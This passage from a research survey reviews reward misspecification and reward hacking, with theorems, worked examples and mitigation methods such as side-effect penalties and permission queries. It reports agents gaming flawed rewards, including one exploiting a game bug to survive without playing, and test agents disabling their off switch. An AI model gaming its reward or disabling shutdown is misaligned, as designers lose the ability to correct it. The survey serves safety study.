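The proof of the first half considers all feasible states with utility of at least m. This set is compact, so the proxy reaches a maximum at some state in it. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute, provided it is above its floor, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must leave the set. For the second half, if the set is not compact, some attribute can grow without bound while utility stays at m or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that rises along such a path, so a robot can maximise it without permanently driving utility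 below m.

Another condition for compactness is easier to check. It uses an attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra utility from raising the attribute slightly, divided by the extra resources this takes. Compactness holds if u and g are sums of separate terms for each attribute, g rises at no less than some fixed rate in each attribute, and each attribute's sensitivity approaches zero without ever rising as the attribute grows. The sensitivity requirement means that the more of something the person has, the less another unit of it is worth relative to the resources it uses.

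### The recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard.

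Suppose every floor is zero. The best state then has 5 units of each attribute (4 × 5² = 100), for a total of 20. A system that maximises the proxy puts everything into revenue and engagement. Each reaches √50, or about 7.07, for a total of about 14.1.

The table shows one possible route to that state, assuming the system uses all available resources, keeps revenue equal to engagement, and keeps diversity equal to well-being.

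| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 18.81 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.00 | 19.48 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first and then falls. The largest drop, almost 12%, comes between the last two rows, where the proxy also makes its smallest gain, 1%.

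The loss also grows with the number of omitted attributes. If the proxy is the sum of n of the four attributes, the final total is 10√n, which is 20 when all four are included. Leaving out one attribute reduces the total to about 17.3, a loss of 13%, and leaving out three reduces it to 10, a loss of half.

These losses are bounded. The example doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it as meeting them. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, so lowering an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. Even if the floors were at −1,000, the system would leave diversity and well-being at zero, and the total would still be 14.1.

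*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example that does meet the conditions. Utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, subject to the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each. If the proxy is x alone and y has a floor of zero, the final state has x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so utility is about 4.25. With a floor of −10, utility is about −5.7, and with a floor of −100, it is about −95.7. Lowering the floor from zero to −100 raises x by less than 0.08, because each further reduction in y frees less room for x under the limit.

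The loss can be unbounded only if the omitted attribute can fall indefinitely and keeps freeing resources and reducing utility as it does. Many safety requirements don't meet these conditions. For example, a vase can't be broken further once it is shattered, and a robot confined to one room can break only the objects in that room.

### Losing ground from where one started

Neth also bases one of his objections to Theorem 2 on the floors. If his two-attribute world starts at (2, 2), maximising x alone raises the total from 4 to 4.25, which is better than doing nothing. The theorem predicts disaster only if the floor is low enough, which it might not be.

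His other objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below −1,000, the feasible states with utility of at least −1,000 are all the feasible states, and that set extends downward without limit. But one can squeeze the utilities in Neth's example into the range between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. The robot would make the same mistake, and the theorem would no longer apply.

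Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits starts above its floor, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that a robot that converges on the proxy's maximum leaves the person worse off than before. The condition doesn't require very low floors, and it works for bounded utility.

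The first row of the recommendation table satisfies the condition, because its starting total is 18.8 and no feasible state with zero well-being scores above 17.3. But the condition is stricter than necessary, since a system that starts with a total of 15 fails it and still ends lower, at 14.1. A system that starts with 3 units of everything, for a total of 12, gains from the same flawed proxy.

Neth distinguishes the loss relative to the best feasible state, which is the regret, from the loss relative to the starting state. In the recommendation example, the regret is always 5.9, while the loss relative to the starting state is 4.7 for the system that starts at 18.8 and −2.1, a gain, for the one that starts at 12. It is worth measuring everything to find out what is missing, and then maximising true utility, if doing so loses less utility than the regret. A designer who doesn't know what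 the reward omits can't calculate either loss.

### Rewards that mention everything

Neth also points out that a proxy need not ignore any attribute entirely. If true utility is a weighted sum and nobody knows the weights, a designer might use the unweighted sum. A proxy could even measure something the designer doesn't care about, because they believe it correlates with something that matters.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute but trade the attributes off differently from human value. Assuming that the set of feasible attribute values is bounded, they prove that such a proxy can push human value down to a level η or below if and only if at least one state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can be raised without lowering another, has a value of η or less. In one of their examples,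 a restaurant agent's proxy rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some such proxies, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

In the recommendation example, suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but weights revenue at 100 and the others at 1. The system then puts nearly everything into revenue, and total utility is about 10.3, which is lower than the 14.1 it reaches when the proxy omits diversity and well-being. A designer who adds every missing term therefore still has to get the weights roughly right.

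A small error in the reward can cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) constructs a simple example in which optimising a reward that only slightly confuses means with ends leads to severe misalignment.

### Agreement on almost every state

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent whose values match those of humans in almost every state of the world. In their finite model, humans and the agent each give every state a value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only that these values differ in at most a fraction β of the states. The agent's values are catastrophic if, as the agent's power to optimise grows, the expected human value of the outcome always falls to that of the worst possible state.

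**Theorem.** Suppose humans value some states more than others and give no state a perfect 1. Then a catastrophic set of values can pass the training test if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.

The proof uses an agent whose values match the human values except in the worst state, which the agent gives a value of 1. A powerful optimiser with these values will go to that state. If β is any smaller, the test allows no disagreement.

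If humans consider some states perfect, the agent has to be wrong about more states for its values to be catastrophic, because any perfect state it still values at 1 would be as attractive to it as the worst state. With n perfect states and at least three different values, catastrophic values can pass if and only if β allows at least n + 1 errors.

Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. If both trains turn, they crash.

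| Switch settings | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states but still causes the crash. With 20 switches, there would be over a million settings, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still choose the worst one.

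The agent's value function in this table does more than omit crashes, however, because it rates a crash above everything else. Suppose the designer instead starts from 0.9, subtracts 0.2 if train 2 turns and 0.5 if train 1 turns, and forgets about crashes. The crash setting then scores 0.2 rather than 0, and the agent still sends both trains straight ahead. The omission does no harm here because turning already lowers the score.

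As Cross and colleagues make clear, the theorem shows that a catastrophic value function can pass the test, but not that training would produce one. They also prove that in a continuous world a catastrophic function that passes always exists, however strict the test. But they build it by adding a narrow spike around the worst state, and they admit that training would not naturally produce such a function. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might yield, which their model does not include.

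The answer depends heavily on that distribution. Suppose training wrongly assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to one of the four railway states, chosen at random. The chance that this is the crash state and its new value exceeds 0.9 is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%. Now suppose a world has a million states, none worth more than 0.9 to humans, and training wrongly assigns random values to 1,000 of them. At least one of the 1,000 will almost certainly score above 0.9, so the agent will pick a state that it overrates. But if the errors fall on states at random, the agent has in effect picked a random state, which isn't necessarily the worst one.

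*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), another paper by Marklund's group, focuses on how bad a random state would be. It argues that in a complex environment nearly all outcomes are close to worthless. It compares two humanoid robots. The first follows a randomly initialised neural network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but safe. The second is superintelligent and maximises a random reward, so it rearranges the world into whatever happens to score highly.

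From this they derive a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a reward must contain to be safe for a highly capable agent:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the largest average probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the difference between the performance the designer requires and roughly what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, although a second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value.

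The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the designer requires a performance of 0.5, an arbitrary reward corresponds to 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. These assumptions are plausible for an agent that can affect the whole world, but much less plausible for a robot that moves boxes.

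### Rewards that can never mislead

A designer might hope to find a reward that leaves something out but never points in the wrong direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define two reward functions as hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable. Two policies may have equal value under one reward and different values under the other, but the two rewards never order them in opposite ways. In the box world, R and R* are hackable because the short route has a higher value under R and the detour has a higher value under R*.

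In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the written reward gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, it is unhackable with respect to the owner's reward, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan with a higher written reward cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. If the written reward also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth 1 point less to the owner.

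Skalse and colleagues' main result is that this safety disappears when the robot can act at random. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. For example, if the written reward omits only the kitchen, a robot that cleans just the attic, with a probability of 60%, scores 0.6 on both the written reward and the owner's. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 50% scores higher on the owner's reward, at 1.5, but lower on the written one, at 0.5.

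The reason is that expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each state and action. It is the sum of their rewards, each multiplied by its visit frequency. An agent can shift these frequencies in very small steps by adjusting its action probabilities. Unless one reward function is constant or the two rank all policies alike, some small shift raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the written reward doesn't prevent this. But if the set of policies is finite, there is at least one unhackable pair of reward functions that is neither equivalent nor constant.

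This result rules out a guarantee but gives little information about harm, because two rewards count as hackable whether the loss is a fraction of a point or a million points. The robot that maximises the written reward always cleans both rewarded rooms, and at worst it leaves the kitchen dirty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability too restrictive a standard for a similar reason, since hardly any useful proxy could meet it.

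That paper proposes a different definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference policy. In the box world, jamming the box counts as hacking if the reference policy takes the detour, but not if it stands still, because standing still has a much lower hidden score than jamming the box.

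### Experiments with more capable agents

The theorems do not show what happens when real learning algorithms optimise a flawed reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made an early attempt to find out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored the agents on the true ones. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the number of neural network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They also varied training time, the precision of actions and the quality of observations.

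In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour. In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars merging onto a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles instead of the average commute time. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars down a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which left those passengers stuck but let the more numerous cars on the highway drive faster.

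The COVID simulation comes closest to a missing requirement, because its flawed reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost, which the true reward included. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports that the larger network tightened social distancing rules much earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive care use and average restrictions low, but it imposed strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection. The smaller network largely avoided that political cost only because it was worse at planning ahead.

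Four of the nine rewards had a wrong weight, and only one of these lowered the true reward as networks grew. The other five measured different concerns from the true reward or covered only part of the domain, and four of these also lowered it. These results fit the idea that omissions are more dangerous than wrong weights, but nine hand-made cases can't establish it. In Riverraid, a wrong weight that had seemed harmless as networks grew did damage in a different test. The penalty for jerky movement was too small, and the agent first improved on the true reward and then got worse as training continued.

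Later work supports the general pattern more clearly than it supports the sudden jumps. Neth cites 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised a learned reward model and saw true performance rise and then fall in much the same way. Marklund and colleagues, however, describe most known examples of reward hacking as benign. The language model results in the previous sections are mixed. The largest model had the best hidden score in Çağatan and Zhao's Boat Race, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than two earlier models in the AI Security Institute's simulations. Neither comparison isolates the effect of capability, because the models also differed in their training.

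### When the harm stays small

The inequality at the start of this section gives one case. Regret is at most k × J_C(π_R), so an omission can't cost much if the penalty is small and violations are rare. In the box world, if a jammed box mattered less than the two steps it saves, the short route would be best even by the designer's own standards. Skalse and colleagues give a similar rule for the cleaning robot: it is safe to overlook details as long as all of them together matter less than any single thing the reward includes. (This applies only to plans without randomness.)

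The harm is also small when the written reward already favours safe behaviour, as with the railway agent that had no reason to turn the trains. In the game Riverraid, Pan and his colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and let them survive without playing.

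Limiting optimisation also helps. In the recommendation table, a system that stops when the proxy reaches 10 achieves the best possible total. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that even if the designer can communicate only a tiny amount of information about the true reward, some proxy, optimised to some level, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The result requires that some of the policies that look equally good beforehand turn out to be better than others. It shows that a suitable level of optimisation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

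Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two further cases. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant and the proxy values the remaining ones correctly, so each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the second, the person keeps changing the proxy so that it always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This works if the robot never wastes resources and doesn't change the world too much between updates. In the recommendation example, the attributes with the lowest values are the most sensitive, so revenue and engagement are the right attributes for the proxy in the first row of the table, but only until all four attributes reach 5.

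Neth objects that this second method requires the person to measure every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests a weaker rule of stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. The person then only has to judge whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard when the damage is delayed or has other possible causes. The written reward doesn't help with this judgment, because the proxy rises in every row of the recommendation table.

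## What can an agent do while the requirement is still unknown?

A designer who suspects that a reward leaves something out, but doesn't know what, can still have the agent act cautiously. If the agent avoided everything the designer never mentioned, it couldn't do its task, so it needs another way to decide what to avoid. Researchers have tried using the setting in which the designer wrote the reward, the agent's ability to pursue other goals, a person's answers to questions, and a policy that already behaves acceptably.

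### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. It assumes that designers write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the design environment, and that the agent knows what that environment contained.

In one example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so her reward function has no penalty for lava. A robot that optimises this reward may drive straight into lava.

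Suppose the true reward for a trajectory ξ is w · f(ξ), where f(ξ) counts the robot's visits to each type of terrain and w gives the points per visit. Let f_R be the average counts when the robot optimises the written reward R in the design environment. The probability that w is what the designer wants is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w · f_R) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the agent sees R, and β measures how well the designer chooses rewards. Z(w) sums exp(β w · f_R′) over every reward R′ the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) means that w becomes more probable only if R leads to better behaviour than the alternatives would have.

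Take two candidates, w and w′, that differ only in the points they give to lava. The design environment had no lava, so every reward Alice could have written would have led to a lava count of zero. The exponential and Z are therefore the same for both candidates, and

P(w | R) / P(w′ | R) = P(w) / P(w′)

In other words, Alice's reward provides no evidence about lava, and the agent should be as uncertain about it as before.

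To act on this uncertainty, the agent draws a sample of candidates and chooses the trajectory whose worst score across the sample is highest. In a made-up example, reaching the target adds 20 points, each dirt cell subtracts 1, and the sampled candidates score a lava cell at −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and the route around the lava crosses eight dirt cells.

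| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 6 | 16 | 26 | 16 | 6 |
| Around the lava | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An agent that maximised the worst case over the candidate rewards would go around the lava. An agent that maximised the average would still drive through it, because averaging over the candidates is equivalent to using one reward with average weights.

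Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst case separately at each step, and found this more robust. Suppose one candidate reward function gives lava −10 and ice 10, and another gives lava 10 and ice −10. A route that crosses one cell of each totals zero under both candidates, so it looks harmless when judged as a whole. When the worst case is taken at each step, both cells score −10 and the route totals −20.

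The formula takes a lot of computation, because calculating Z requires working out the robot's behaviour under every reward Alice might have written. One approximation samples only some of those rewards. Another treats f_R as if it came from β expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward from behaviour.

The experiments used design maps of dirt and grass and test maps with 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, the method avoided lava reliably. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numerical readings per cell and no lava indicator. The method still did well when Alice's reward was a linear function of the raw readings. Results were much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

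Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even something good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot should eventually use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. Their method also depends on the prior giving some weight to a reward close to the true one. With linear rewards, this condition can fail if the robot describes terrain with poor features, such as the red, green and blue values of its colour.

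Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) raise a more serious objection in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct for the design environment. The method can protect the agent from lava that Alice never saw, but not from a mistake in the reward about something already in that environment.

This can go badly wrong in the box world. Suppose the designer could have written a reward that leads to the short route or one that leads to the detour, and wrote the first. Suppose also that, before seeing the reward, the agent considers it equally likely that the designer would subtract 10 points for a jammed box or none. If the designer would subtract 10, the short route is worth 35 and the detour 43. Otherwise, they are worth 45 and 43. With β = 0.5, a designer who minds a jammed box would write the first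 reward with a probability of 1.8%, and one who doesn't would write it with a probability of 73%. The probability that the designer minds therefore falls from 50% to 2.4%, because the agent treats the designer's oversight as strong evidence that the box doesn't matter.

### Penalising lasting changes

Krakovna and colleagues don't try to infer what the designer wants. They add a general penalty for disrupting the environment:

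R(s, a) − λ × d(s′; b)

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The approach assumes that harmful side effects usually close off options and that the baseline is acceptable.

Their measure of deviation is relative reachability:

d(s′; b) = average over all states y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s′, y), 0)

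The undiscounted reach(x, y) is the highest probability of getting from x to y under any policy. A discounted version also accounts for how long getting there takes.

Suppose the box world had only ten states, all reachable before the push. If the irreversible push into the corner makes seven of them unreachable, the deviation is 0.7. A sideways push might make only one state unreachable, for a deviation of 0.1. The agent can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting position. The detour earns two fewer visible points than the short route. If each push is penalized once, the agent takes the detour when λ × (0.7 − 0.1) is more than 2, so λ must be above about 3.3.

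A cruder penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the exact baseline state would give both pushes the maximum deviation of 1. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent jammed the box under this penalty with every baseline tested, but achieved nearly optimal hidden performance under relative reachability.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a related method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total of the i-th auxiliary reward that the agent could collect after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes in these values, and the agent then maximises a modified reward:

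penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / (sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

The table scores the two pushes with three made-up auxiliary rewards and λ = 0.67, the default in the paper.

| Action | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | Penalty | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Push into the corner | 70 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 0.168 |
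| Push sideways | 99 | 79 | 61 | 3 | 0.008 |

In the paper's version of the box world, reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a two-step delay reduces the value of that point by only 0.8%. The agent therefore has much more to lose by jamming the box than by taking the detour.

Turner and colleagues chose their auxiliary rewards at random. This works because goals that seem unrelated often depend on the same things, so an action that interferes with one usually interferes with others. As few as five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later reported that, in larger environments, preserving the value of a single random reward let the agent complete its task and avoid many side effects.

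#### Which baseline?

The results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, can lead the agent to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal without touching the sushi, but with the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led it to take the sushi off the belt, because the sushi can't be restored once the customer eats it.

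A second option is to penalize differences between the present state and the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. In another environment, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

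The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. Both papers recommend this stepwise baseline, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on fixes this, but it requires a good model of the environment.

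Turner and colleagues use an off switch to show how much this can matter. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 point per step while the agent is on, the discount factor is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it immediately is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. If the penalty instead compared disabling the switch with being shut down, it would be close to 250.

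Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one for every task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which restates the attainable utility penalty, leaves the designer to specify the baseline action.

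#### Does the penalty block changes people want?

Some tasks require irreversible changes. A strict rule against such changes would stop a cook from breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues say this is why they use a penalty instead. A large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while a small saving in time doesn't justify breaking a vase. But a large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty for serious damage.

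Deciding whether to penalise improvements is harder. Relative reachability penalises only lost options, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, which can discourage useful changes. Turner and colleagues defend penalising gains because an agent that avoids being shut down gains options compared with one that accepts it, so disabling the off switch would incur no penalty if only losses counted. In their experiments, a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, whereas the full version left it alone and was the only one to pass all five tests.

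The two papers conflict on one of these results. Turner and colleagues found that an agent using attainable utility preservation with the starting state as baseline disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested starting-state penalties in an off-switch environment taken from Turner's group and found that none of the agents disabled it. The implementations differ, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

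Both methods also require the designer to choose λ. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one with the highest hidden performance, but a designer who doesn't know the requirement can't calculate that score. Turner and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent begins to do its task. In their environments, an agent with λ above 1 never reaches the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and gives up every auxiliary reward.

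Even with a good λ, these penalties protect only against harm that changes what the agent can do later. In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to sail clockwise. Sailing the wrong way leaves every tile reachable, so undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize it.

### Asking before acting

The agent can ask a person what it may change, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) propose in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They describe the state by a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open, and divide the features into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the features it is unsure about unchanged until a person gives permission. They assume that the list includes every feature that matters and that the agent has a complete model of how its actions affect these features.

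The agent first narrows down which features to ask about, because asking about all of them would be tedious. A feature is relevant only if the agent's best policy would change it under some combination of answers. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch and could cross a carpet, move boxes or open doors to get there. One of the boxes and one of the doors are not on the best route whatever the person answers, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

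Suppose the robot has these four routes to the switch, with made-up values:

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | Carpet | 20 |
| Through the door, moving the box | Door, box | 17 |
| Through the door, around the box | Door | 14 |
| The long way | None | 10 |

The robot may interrupt the person once and ask about two features. Let u(Q, F) be the value of the best permitted route after the robot asks about the features in Q, when F is the set of features the person is happy for it to change. The robot chooses the Q with the smallest maximum regret:

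max regret(Q) = max over Q′ and F of u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F)

Regret here compares one query with another of the same size, and not with the best possible policy.

| The robot asks about | Worst case for this query | Value reached | Best value with another query | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only door and box may change | 14 | 17 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | Only door and box may change | 10 | 17 | 7 |
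| Door and box | Only carpet may change | 10 | 20 | 10 |

It should therefore ask about the carpet and the door. If the person refuses both, it can still take the long way.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the query with the smallest maximum regret without checking every query. In 1,500 simulated trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets, it matched an exhaustive search wherever they ran both, and took much less time. A greedy method, which builds its query in steps without reconsidering earlier choices, did nearly as well for small queries but fell behind for medium-sized ones.

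This algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe, such as the long way round. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that has no such policy. The robot asks one question at a time, trying to ask as few as possible, until it finds a safe way to reach its goal or proves that none exists.

In a version of their example, a robot has two routes. Both require it to open a door, after which one route involves moving a box and the other dirtying a rug. The chance that the person allows it is 50% for the door and 60% each for the box and the rug. If the robot asks about the door first, a refusal settles the matter. Otherwise it asks about the box, and if the answer is no, about the rug. The expected number of questions is

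1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7

It might seem better to start with the box, since the person is more likely to say yes. If the answer is yes, the robot still has to ask about the door, for a total of two questions. If the answer is no, it has to ask about the rug and then, if the rug is allowed, about the door. The expected number is then

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24

Asking about the door first is better because both routes depend on it. Finding the best order of questions takes too long when there are many features, but Zhang and colleagues report that their algorithm comes close with much less computation.

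A robot can uncover a missing requirement by asking questions, because a person who never thought of the rug may well object when asked about it. But the answer helps only if the question makes the right distinction. In the box world, the box blocks the way, so the robot has to ask permission to move it. The designer says yes, since the task requires it, and the robot pushes the box into the corner. Zhang and colleagues mention that a person may want to allow only certain changes, such as moving a box a short distance. The robot can ask about such restrictions, but each one adds to the number of possible questions, and someone first has to think of "not into a corner".

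### Staying close to a trusted policy

If an existing policy behaves acceptably, such as one that imitates human drivers, the agent can try to improve on it without straying too far. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan prove that this can protect hidden performance even if nobody knows what the written reward leaves out. They assume that the written reward is a reasonable guide to hidden performance as long as the agent does the kinds of things the trusted policy does.

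Let μ_π(s, a) be the fraction of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. In this subsection, J_R(π) is the average reward per step, weighted by these fractions, instead of the total. Let π₀ be the trusted policy, and let r be the correlation between R and R* over the states and actions it visits. The standard deviations of the two rewards over the same visits are σ_R and σ_R*. The distance between the two policies is their chi-squared divergence:

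χ² = average over π's visits of μ_π(s, a) / μ_π₀(s, a) − 1

**Theorem.** Suppose that r is positive and that π never takes an action in a state where π₀ never takes it. Then

(J_R*(π) − J_R*(π₀)) / σ_R* ≥ (1/r) × [ (J_R(π) − J_R(π₀)) / σ_R − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The left side is the gain in hidden performance. The right side is positive only if the visible gain is large enough for the distance the agent has moved from the trusted policy. This suggests maximising

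J_R(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R √(1 − r²)

The trusted policy π₀ has a distance of zero from itself, so a policy that maximises this expression scores at least as well on it as π₀ does. The theorem then implies that the maximising policy's hidden performance can't be lower than that of π₀, though it might not be higher.

Suppose a robot earns a visible reward of 0 per step for standing idle, 1 for pushing a box across a bare floor and 2 for pushing it across a rug, which is quicker. The hidden rewards for these actions are 0, 1 and −3. The trusted policy rarely uses the rug, so the visible and hidden rewards have a correlation of about 0.62 under that policy.

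| Policy | Idle | Bare floor | Rug | J_R | J_R* | Guaranteed change in J_R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Busier | 20% | 78% | 2% | 0.82 | 0.72 | at least 0.12 |
| Rug only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −3.00 | at least −4.84 |

The theorem guarantees that the busier policy is an improvement, but does not guarantee this for the policy that uses only the rug. However, the busier policy also crosses the rug twice as often as the trusted one. The guarantee does not limit excess cost because it applies to hidden performance, in which more deliveries can make up for more dirt.

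The condition on new actions is also important because the penalty can disappear. Suppose that the trusted policy never crosses a rug, and that rugs are the only thing the designer forgot. Then R and R* agree on everything the trusted policy does, so r is 1, λ is 0, and there is no penalty. The agent stays off the rug only because it must not do anything the trusted policy never does.

A designer who doesn't know R* can't calculate r, so has to guess λ. The experiments avoided this problem by trying a range of values and reporting results for the one with the best true reward. The table gives median true rewards for four environments, including the tomato-watering world described earlier.

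| Environment | Trusted policy | Written reward only | With χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

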